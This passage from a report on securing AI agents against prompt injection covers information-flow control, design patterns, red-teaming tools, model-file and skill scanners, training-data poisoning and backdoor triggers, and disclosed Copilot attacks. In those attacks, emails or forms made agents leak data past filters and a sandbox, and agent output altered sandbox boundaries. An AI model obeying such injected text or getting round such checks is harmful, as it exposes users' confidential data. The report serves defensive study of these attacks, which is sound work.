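CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Microsoft's FIDES also uses this technique, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. A label can record who may read a piece of data, R, and who could have written it, W. If the agent derives z from x and y, then:

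- R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)
- W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

For example, suppose the employee, her manager and the auditor may read one report, but only the employee and her manager may read another. A summary of both may go only to the employee and her manager. If a stranger wrote one of the reports, he also counts as a possible author of the summary.

The policy engine can then enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it, and may send information only to people the label lists as readers. Under these rules, once a stranger's email enters a simple agent's token sequence, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so the agent can no longer send anything.

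FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. An isolated reader can answer questions about the text in a fixed format, and the label records how much information that format can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three. A company might let a one-bit answer influence an action, but not free text. This is a sensible compromise for sorting mail, but if the answer decides whether to pay an invoice, an attacker who controls that one bit can still get the invoice paid.

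With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Both of these models are now old. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, CaMeL without policies did much better than FIDES had, probably because CaMeL's planner never sees untrusted text, whereas the model in FIDES can read a variable's contents before choosing its next step.

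FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent writes to a lawyer only when a contract contains a certain clause, the lawyer can guess that the clause is there. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any outward action once the agent has read something secret. Like CaMeL, FIDES does not protect the user from a false answer.

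### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable safety guarantees. They suggest building agents that do less, and describe six design patterns for doing so.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool output |
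| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles values that only an isolated reader has seen | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, within the policy |
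| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits jobs such as collecting the month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate, isolated model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which he could also do by sending a fake one, but he cannot make the agent open other files.

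For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend planning in advance or separating the planner from the reader. They expect little loss of usefulness in most cases, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. The later tests make this look optimistic. Planning works for "send today's schedule to my manager", but many of the tasks lost in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests needed an extra step that the agent could identify only after looking at the data.

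### Two rules of thumb

Few companies will build an interpreter, so simpler advice has spread, such as avoiding what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three, like the email assistant, can follow a stranger's instructions to find secret information and send it out.

Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns this into a limit. In a session without human approval, an agent should have no more than two of three properties. The first two are the same as in the trifecta. The third is broader because it covers agents that can change anything, as well as those that can communicate externally. The company could therefore limit the assistant to reading mail, or have the employee approve each message it sends, moves or deletes.

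In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports from a June 2026 conference that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security, called both rules helpful for limiting damage but not complete defences. Fogel said research had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties, although the article does not name any. He described Meta's rule as a limit on the trifecta's three properties, and on that reading the attacker goals that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list include examples of such attacks. An assistant that cannot write to outsiders could still delete a security alert from the inbox, or email a colleague and ask him to approve a payment. Meta's own version covers both cases because each action changes something, but it would still allow a read-only assistant to give the employee a false summary.

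Avoiding the trifecta is therefore reasonable protection against data theft, the danger it describes. A company more worried about fraud or lost messages should not rely on it and should follow Meta's broader rule.

Fogel also said that allow-lists had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. This is plausible when a list contains only the names of commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to two ordinary commands for finding and moving files, and point out that an injection could still use them to put confidential files on a public drive. Allow-lists are much safer if they also restrict the values in each call, as CaMeL's policies do, so Fogel's objection is a good reason to write stricter lists rather than abandon them.

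### Approval and sandboxes

The Rule of Two and CaMeL both rely on a person to decide when the software cannot. The employee can judge things that no policy covers, such as whether she meant to send the figures to this auditor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a vigilant user would stop many attacks on an email assistant. They add that reviewing a message is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice interface, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

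Vigilance is hard to maintain. Suppose the employee receives 40 approval requests a day and one in a thousand is an attack. She would approve harmless requests for about five working weeks, on average, between attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. His case shows that experts make mistakes when tired, but it is one anecdote, and it concerns phishing rather than approving an agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and Costa and colleagues also warn about tired users, but neither group gives a measured rate of wrong approvals.

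People would presumably pay more attention to each request if there were fewer of them, which is a reason to ask only when a policy cannot settle the matter. In Xu and colleagues' tests, requests for confirmation caused 8–12% of CapLite's failures, or roughly 6–9% of all tasks. An employee could probably handle that many requests. The researchers left every request unanswered and counted the task as failed, so their results do not show whether people would have answered correctly.

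A sandbox limits an agent without requiring a person to approve its actions. It is an isolated environment in which the agent can run programs, with access only to the files and network connections it needs. If an injection makes a coding agent run a destructive command, the damage stays inside the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing wherever possible and say it need not make an agent less useful, but they note that information can still leave through the agent's legitimate output. The email assistant's legitimate output includes sending mail, so a sandbox would not prevent the theft of the March figures.

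An agent's permissions should also exclude the files and settings that define the boundaries of its sandbox. Fogel described cases in which an agent's own output changed those boundaries.

### Adoption by late 2026

There is little evidence that products use the more ambitious designs. The CaMeL tests by Xu, Ma, Peters-Gill and their colleagues all used research code, and Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES. Vendors describe simpler measures for their own systems, such as OpenAI's sandboxing and Anthropic's Auto Mode. These measures put limits outside the model, but they are not evidence that any email assistant on sale checks where a recipient's address came from.

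Adopting CaMeL takes a lot of preparation. The planner writes code to handle tool output it has not seen, so the developer must document the exact format of every tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as a modest, one-time job. Policies need more work because somebody has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data, and revise those decisions when the tools change.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software intended to replace handwritten policies. The software records an agent's normal work during a trial period, then permits only the sequences of tool calls and the kinds of input it recorded. It can also generalise from examples, turning several colleagues' addresses into a rule that allows any address at the company. This shortens the policy, but would also allow the fraudulent request to a colleague described above.

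The method also assumes that no attack occurs during the trial period. The software can discard rare events, and staff can review the records, but an injection that arrived often enough could become part of the normal behaviour the policy allows. A company would therefore do better to run the trial on mail it has already checked than on its live inbox.

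## Checking models, data and add-ons before use

Before its email assistant reads a live inbox, a company can check it and its components in four main ways.

| Check | What goes in | What it examines | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | The finished application | Its responses to attacks | A success rate for each kind of attack | Attacks the tool did not try |
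| Model-file scan | A model file | Code that would run on loading | A warning or a clean result | Functions missing from its list, and backdoors in the weights |
| Backdoor scan | A model's weights | Signs of a memorised trigger | A ranked list of possible triggers | Backdoors whose output varies |
| Add-on scan | Instructions and code | Suspicious commands and wording | A verdict or risk level | Harm that depends on context |

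### Automated red-teaming

Three free tools carry out much of the routine attack testing. Garak, which Nvidia maintains, sends a model prepared attacks from a large library and checks each answer, sometimes just by searching for certain words. It then reports the share of answers that passed for each kind of attack.

Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building attacks. The tester chooses a goal and a target, and PyRIT can translate or reword prompts, or have a second model converse with the target and adapt to its replies. A scorer, often another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. Promptfoo, which Wavestone used in its comparison, uses a model to write attacks tailored to a description of the application. For the email assistant, these might try to make it send a customer's invoice to an outsider.

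Scoring is the weak point of all three. A scorer that checks only the assistant's answer could record a pass even if the assistant sent the invoice before refusing. Model-based scorers also make mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

Whether an application passes also depends on decisions people make before and after the test. In the procedure OWASP AI Exchange recommends, testers first set aside attacks whose consequences the company would accept. The application then fails if the remaining harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. An application can therefore pass even if some attacks succeed, and two companies with the same results can reach different verdicts. The guide also recommends that testers list the kinds of attack they did not try and treat those gaps as findings.

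It also recommends testing permission limits without the model. The tester sends a forbidden tool call, such as an email to an unknown address, straight to the software that is supposed to block it. If the rule exists only in the system prompt, nothing blocks the call. A red-teaming tool might never reveal this gap, because the model may refuse every attack in the tool's library.

The choice of tool can also decide the result, as Palit and Woods's tests of Azure's filter showed.

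### Large collections of similar attacks

Developers also use successful attacks for training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* tested the assumption that a tool that finds more of these attacks will produce a more robust agent. Zorz (2026) reported the results for Help Net Security on 20 November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models. Each tool trains a language model to write prompt injections and rewards it whenever one hijacks the agent. Training used 560 pairs of tasks, each made up of one task the user wants done and one the attacker wants done.

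The researchers then trained copies of the agents on each tool's successful injections. In one version, they rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. In the other, they trained it to imitate its own behaviour when there was no attack. They tested the trained agents on 40 new pairs of tasks, using three attacks not used in training. One was static, and the other two could revise each injection about 250 times. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates.

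| Model and training | Injections collected: RL-Hammer | Injections collected: PISmith | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked after PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
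| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. However, two of those three differences were only one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections were almost the same size. The finding therefore depends mostly on the first row. If the two Qwen agents were equally robust, a gap of 19 to 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

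The agent trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on fewer, but both were probably harder to hijack than the untrained Qwen model. Zorz points out that the researchers chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model.

The proposed explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, it gets more reward for reusing it on other tasks than for looking for a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so superficial changes can be enough.

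The researchers estimated repetition indirectly. They had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. The grade levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama for RL-Hammer, and stopped rising early in the run for PISmith. This is reasonable evidence that the later injections added few new ideas, although it depends on a model's judgement and on one family of comparison attacks.

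The researchers' own attack tool earns an extra reward for strategies it has not used before. It collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, and the agents trained on them had the lowest hijacking rates in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20.0%. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage if it is varied. The collections also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers sampled them, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

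An agent can also have a low hijacking rate because it does less. The Llama agent completed 40% of harmless tasks before training and about 16% after imitation training on the collection from either published tool. With the full PIPETTE method, which also teaches the agent to check each action against the user's request, it completed 41%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in up to 10% of cases against the three models tested with them. The attacking model was small and had no instructions about the defence, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

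Buyers therefore learn little from a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks unless the vendor also shows how many different techniques those attacks represent. Buyers can rarely find this out. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier tools for generating injections are designed to produce successful attacks, without explicitly targeting variety. Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4 rewarded new techniques, but the company did not publish how many it covered. OpenAI says one of its aims for GPT-Red is a larger and more diverse supply of attacks.

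### Model files that run code

Loading a model should only read numbers into memory. However, many model files use pickle, a Python format that can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object, and these can call any Python function. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that an attacker can therefore make the file run a program on the computer of anyone who loads it, even before the assistant reads any input, such as an email.

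Most defences either look for dangerous functions or allow only safe ones. Scanners such as PickleScan and ModelScan usually read a file's instructions without running them and compare the functions with a list of forbidden ones. Defenders can also load the file in a controlled environment and watch what it does. A restricted loader refuses any function that is not on a list of permitted ones.

Kellas and colleagues tested several of these tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used the same files to test PickleScan, Fickling and a new runtime detector called ModelShield.

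| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file load | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Watches behaviour | 37 | 0 |
| Fickling | Analyses the instructions | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 0 | 51 |

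The scanners that use blocklists caught most of the malicious files, but a blocklist can never be complete. ModelScan's misses mostly involved functions its developers had not listed, or content that the file fetched only while loading. The tools that monitor behaviour raised no false alarms but missed over 40% of the malicious files. ModelTracer, for example, did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

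Fickling's result reflects a poor fit with these files more than a weakness in its approach. It could not read PyTorch's archive format and crashed on some instructions. *DITTO* (2026) found a similar problem on other files. Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models because by default it permits only a few basic functions, and models routinely need others.

False-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless files the tester picks. PickleScan flagged 6% of the harmless files in the table but 25.4% of the 697 that it scanned for *DITTO*. The 697 included models that Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, had labelled "Unsafe", and PickleScan flagged all of those models. Even at the 6% rate, a developer who downloads models regularly will see many false warnings and may start to ignore them.

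Restricted loaders are safer because they block even functions that nobody anticipated, but they also block some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some software libraries switch the loader off to avoid this problem, so users must rely on scanners and their own judgement. One model that the loader would refuse had over a million downloads and carried a scanner warning, although Kellas and colleagues found it harmless when they reviewed it by hand.

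PickleBall reduces the problem by analysing the library that produced a model and permitting only the functions that such models need. It loaded 79.8% of the harmless files, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Nobody has ruled out that an attacker could still combine permitted functions to do harm.

Scanners also need to recognise a file's format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners built into Hugging Face with malicious files in several formats. PickleScan detected none of the new test attacks because it did not treat the files as pickle, and another scanner classed two of them as "not a model". Hugging Face shows users the most severe verdict from its scanners, which is sensible but does not help if none of them can read the file.

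SafeTensors is a safer format because it stores only a model's weights and has no instructions for calling functions, so there is nothing for a scanner to find. Yet Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025. Many of them offered both formats. The company building the email assistant should choose SafeTensors wherever it can and make sure its software does not load a pickle copy from the same repository.

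### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

A model saved in a safe format can still have learned unwanted behaviour. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before meaningless text. About 250 of these documents made models of every size produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but 100 did not do so reliably.

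Developers cannot count on a larger dataset to dilute poisoned documents. The same 250 documents worked against both the smallest and largest models tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text and the documents were a far smaller share of its data. This contradicts the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data.

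Spot checks are also unlikely to find it. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. A reviewer who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would then have to recognise it.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and the main experiments did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to leak data or write insecure code. Leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiments also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering.

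In smaller experiments with fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. This matters to a company that trains its assistant on old correspondence, because a stranger can send it 250 emails in an afternoon. The company does control this data, so it could leave out mail from unknown senders, but the assistant would then learn less about how to answer them.

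If the poisoning has already happened, the company can look for signs of it in the finished model. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Language models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text from its training, then searches that text for fragments that might be triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable, so the scanner scores and ranks the fragments by these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

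The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company can scan a model it has downloaded but not one it uses through a commercial service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find. The Microsoft researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and do not present the scanner as a complete solution. A clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor, though a suspicious one is a good reason to reject it.

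### Scanners for skills and tool servers

The calendar add-on could be a skill, a package of written instructions for an agent, often with some scripts. In a malicious skill, the harmful content can be in the scripts, the instructions or a combination of the two. According to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner looks for known patterns, analyses the code and can also use a language model to assess what the skill is meant to do.

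*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. The researchers collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated most of the rest with a language model, keeping only those that behaved harmfully when an agent ran them in a sandbox. The table shows six of the configurations.

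| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Real malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | at least 92% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Cisco, without language model | 35.6% | 9.6% | – |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

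Sentry's last figure is a minimum, calculated from its results on the four most common kinds of real attack.

Language models help scanners detect malicious skills because the same command can be legitimate in one skill and an attack in another. For example, a skill that connects to a calendar has good reason to ask for a password, but one that converts units does not. Scanners that use language models can compare what a skill does with its purpose, but they also flag many harmless skills that install software or run commands.

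Snyk found 76 malicious skills among 3,984 in one study of the ClawHub marketplace, according to Guo and colleagues. With those numbers, Sentry's scanner would catch about 75 of the 76 and raise about 915 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 13 would be real. A company that installs five skills a year might manage that, but a marketplace that receives hundreds a day would need a large review team.

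VirusTotal caught few of the malicious skills overall but most of those from real attacks. Two accounts had published 81% of the real malicious skills, and most of them delivered ordinary malware, which VirusTotal is built to recognise. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered ordinary malware, but less than 17% of three other kinds. A test on real attacks alone would have made VirusTotal look excellent, but a company would learn little from the result about how it would perform against the next campaign.

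VirusTotal's false-positive rate is also less impressive than it looks. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from ClawHub, which uses VirusTotal for screening and had already screened them, so harmless skills that VirusTotal would have flagged were less likely to be in the test.

Sentry caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks in the study's detailed results, although the abstract says that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Detection rates fell sharply for other scanners. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions alone.

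Detectors built to screen text while an agent runs were poor at telling malicious skills from harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 26% of the malicious skills and 31% of the harmless ones, while DataSentinel flagged nearly everything. Guo and colleagues also added such a detector and a conventional software scanner to Sentry, but even the best combination gave no improvement.

### When scanners disagree

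*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh marketplace. Three were the marketplace's own, one was Cisco's, and the researchers built the fifth on GPT-5.3.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Number of skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
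| All five | 33 |

At least one of the five scanners flagged 31% of the skills, but 72% of those were flagged by only one. GPT-5.3 flagged a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged only a tenth of those that GPT-5.3 flagged. A company could therefore accept or reject the same calendar skill depending on which scanner it used.

Nobody knows how many of these skills were malicious, so low agreement does not show which scanner is wrong. The scanners may also look for different things. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged as serious, and had a language model compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

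This suggests that most of the alerts were false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many were real. The model read only part of each project, and an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers reviewed 18 projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but that sample is too small to rule out a malicious share of up to about 15% at 95% confidence. The analysis also left out ClawHub, where Guo and colleagues found real malicious skills, because its skills come without a surrounding project.

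Scanners can miss harmful content because they do not check the part of the package that contains it. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 compromised skills whose harmful content lay outside the text and code that scanners normally inspect. None flagged more than 11.1% of them, and most of the alerts concerned features also found in the clean versions. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector that reads only the instruction file and sends suspicious skills to a human reviewer, so it does not cover harmful behaviour found only in the accompanying code.

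None of these comparisons covers tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent tools over a standard connection. OWASP AI Exchange notes that these servers can have conventional weaknesses such as SQL injection. A company that connects its assistant to one should therefore also test the server as ordinary web software. If someone else runs the server, they can change it after the company has checked it.

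Skills can change after a check too. Skills.sh lists skills but downloads them from their authors' pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills across two marketplaces that pointed to seven abandoned addresses, which a stranger could have taken over. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies of skills. A company can also protect itself by keeping the exact copy it scanned and scanning every update before installing it.

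## Attacks and responses in real use

Once in service, the email assistant reads messages that nobody has checked. Its closest real counterpart is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mail and files. Researchers have repeatedly found ways for outsiders to steal data through Copilot.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, a team called Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it had named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws). An attacker could exploit it by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team considered it the first such "zero-click" flaw found in an AI product.

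Copilot answers a question by retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the model's token sequence, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attack used this in four steps:

1. The attacker's email arrived in the employee's mailbox. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not flag it.
2. The employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with her own documents.
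3. The model followed the instructions in the email and put confidential text into its answer, in a form that would carry it outside the company.
4. A filter that removes links from answers should have prevented this, but the attack got around it.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe the theft as a chain of several such bypasses. Microsoft used more than one filter, but an attacker who studied the system could defeat them one after another.

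Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It finished the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anybody exploited the flaw maliciously. Microsoft said that attackers had not reached any sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*.

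### A warning that did not stop the data

Companies use another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, to build their own agents, for example to handle enquiries that customers send through a form on a website. Capsule Security found that an outsider could type instructions into such a form and the agent would follow them. The agent could then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from a connected list and email them to the outsider.

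According to an article on longform.social, Capsule's researchers found that the data in this case got out even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. This would count as a catch in a benchmark that measures detection rates, but as a successful attack in a test of the whole application. Detection rates like those in Liu's tests therefore overstate the protection a company gets if its software raises an alert but lets the action continue.

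A developer may have a good reason to let the agent continue after a detector flags a message. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that blocked everything it flagged would stop about 1,000 harmless messages a day in the imagined inbox. But a person who reviews alerts in the afternoon cannot take back an email that the agent sent in the morning. One compromise is to block a flagged agent only when it tries to do something that nobody can undo, such as sending customer data to an unknown address.

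Microsoft gave the Copilot Studio flaw the identifier CVE-2026-21520 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It deployed a fix on 15 January 2026, and Capsule disclosed the flaw publicly in April, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which Salesforce also patched.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's patch data, lists the flaw's status as "Not Exploited" and the attack as low in complexity, requiring no account and no user action. A statistical forecast on the same page gives a 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days, which is higher than for about 70% of the flaws it covers. Most published flaws of any kind are unlikely to be exploited in a given month, so prompt injection is not unusual in having few known crimes despite many known flaws.

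### Eighteen months later

Researchers kept finding ways to attack Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw that attackers could exploit if a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. In August 2026, the security company Varonis published CoSnitch, which also used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about*. Microsoft fixed both on its own servers.

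In December 2026, the EchoLeak team, by then at Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks, together called ReLeak. They used AI agents to write and test hostile emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's protections against injection failed to stop any of the three. The attacks sent data out through an image, through a document Copilot had generated, or directly from the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft had meant to cut that sandbox off from outside networks, so the third attack defeated a containment measure as well as a detector.

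Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November. Cato knew of no customers harmed by them, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

That judgement is harsher than the evidence supports. These cases show that skilled researchers could still get through in 2026, but not what share of attacks Microsoft's classifier detected. It may have stopped thousands of other attempts that nobody wrote about, and each new attack may have taken far more work than the last. Still, a company can't treat a patched injection flaw as the end of the problem. Gavish (2026) takes the same view of Google's office software in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from.

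Some fixes also cover very little. Researchers who attacked their own Copilot Studio agent wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months. Their tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that now recognised the specific text of their attack.

### Demonstrations and crimes

All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. In another, Zenity Labs replicated an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, and got the replica to email customer data to an attacker. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report sobering but expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports, because security researchers have overhyped too many.

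It is reasonable to suspect exaggeration, since many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection. Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune that he would be "terrified" if he led a company introducing AI agents. But Microsoft's patches show that the flaws were real, and any exaggeration is about how likely criminals are to use them.

Public records blur the distinction between attacks and flaws found before any known attack. The title of the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) suggests a crime with victims, but its AI-generated summary describes flaws that Capsule discovered and the two companies patched. Counting such titles as attacks would overestimate the number of attacks.

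MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, an entry in the register of software flaws, classifies the Copilot Studio flaw as command injection, a category that also covers attacks on software with no language model. Counting entries by category would therefore not separate prompt injection from much older problems.

### Injections on the open web

Anyone can search the public web, so researchers can look for hostile instructions there without waiting for victims to report them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), the most thorough count, covered 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's public archive of web pages for October 2025. Software searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and two reviewers then checked the matches, taking them as a group where many were alike.

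More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

Khodayari and colleagues also searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and some injections appear in more than one row.

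| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The most common template contains an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the model's system prompt and four targeted secrets. Another 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database.

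Site operators placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often to annoy or repel the companies that collect web text for AI. Only 220 came from users who had posted on someone else's site, for example in a comment. These are more dangerous because an agent or its owner may trust the site.

Khodayari and colleagues tested these injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and the smaller models complied most often. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The structure probably helps because it shows that an instruction is in a comment or a hidden element.

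For the email assistant, this suggests passing messages to the model with their structure intact. Liu found that removing field names reduced one detector's false alarms. The two results concern different components, so a developer could give the detector the text without field names and the model the full version.

The count comes from a search for known phrases, so it misses injections that read like polite requests, which is how a careful criminal would probably write them. The search also makes the injections look more alike than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% try to override the model's task directly, but many of their search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the search was bound to find mostly that kind. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends with a page and a browser does not display. A model reads these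 injections only if its browsing tool passes the headers on.

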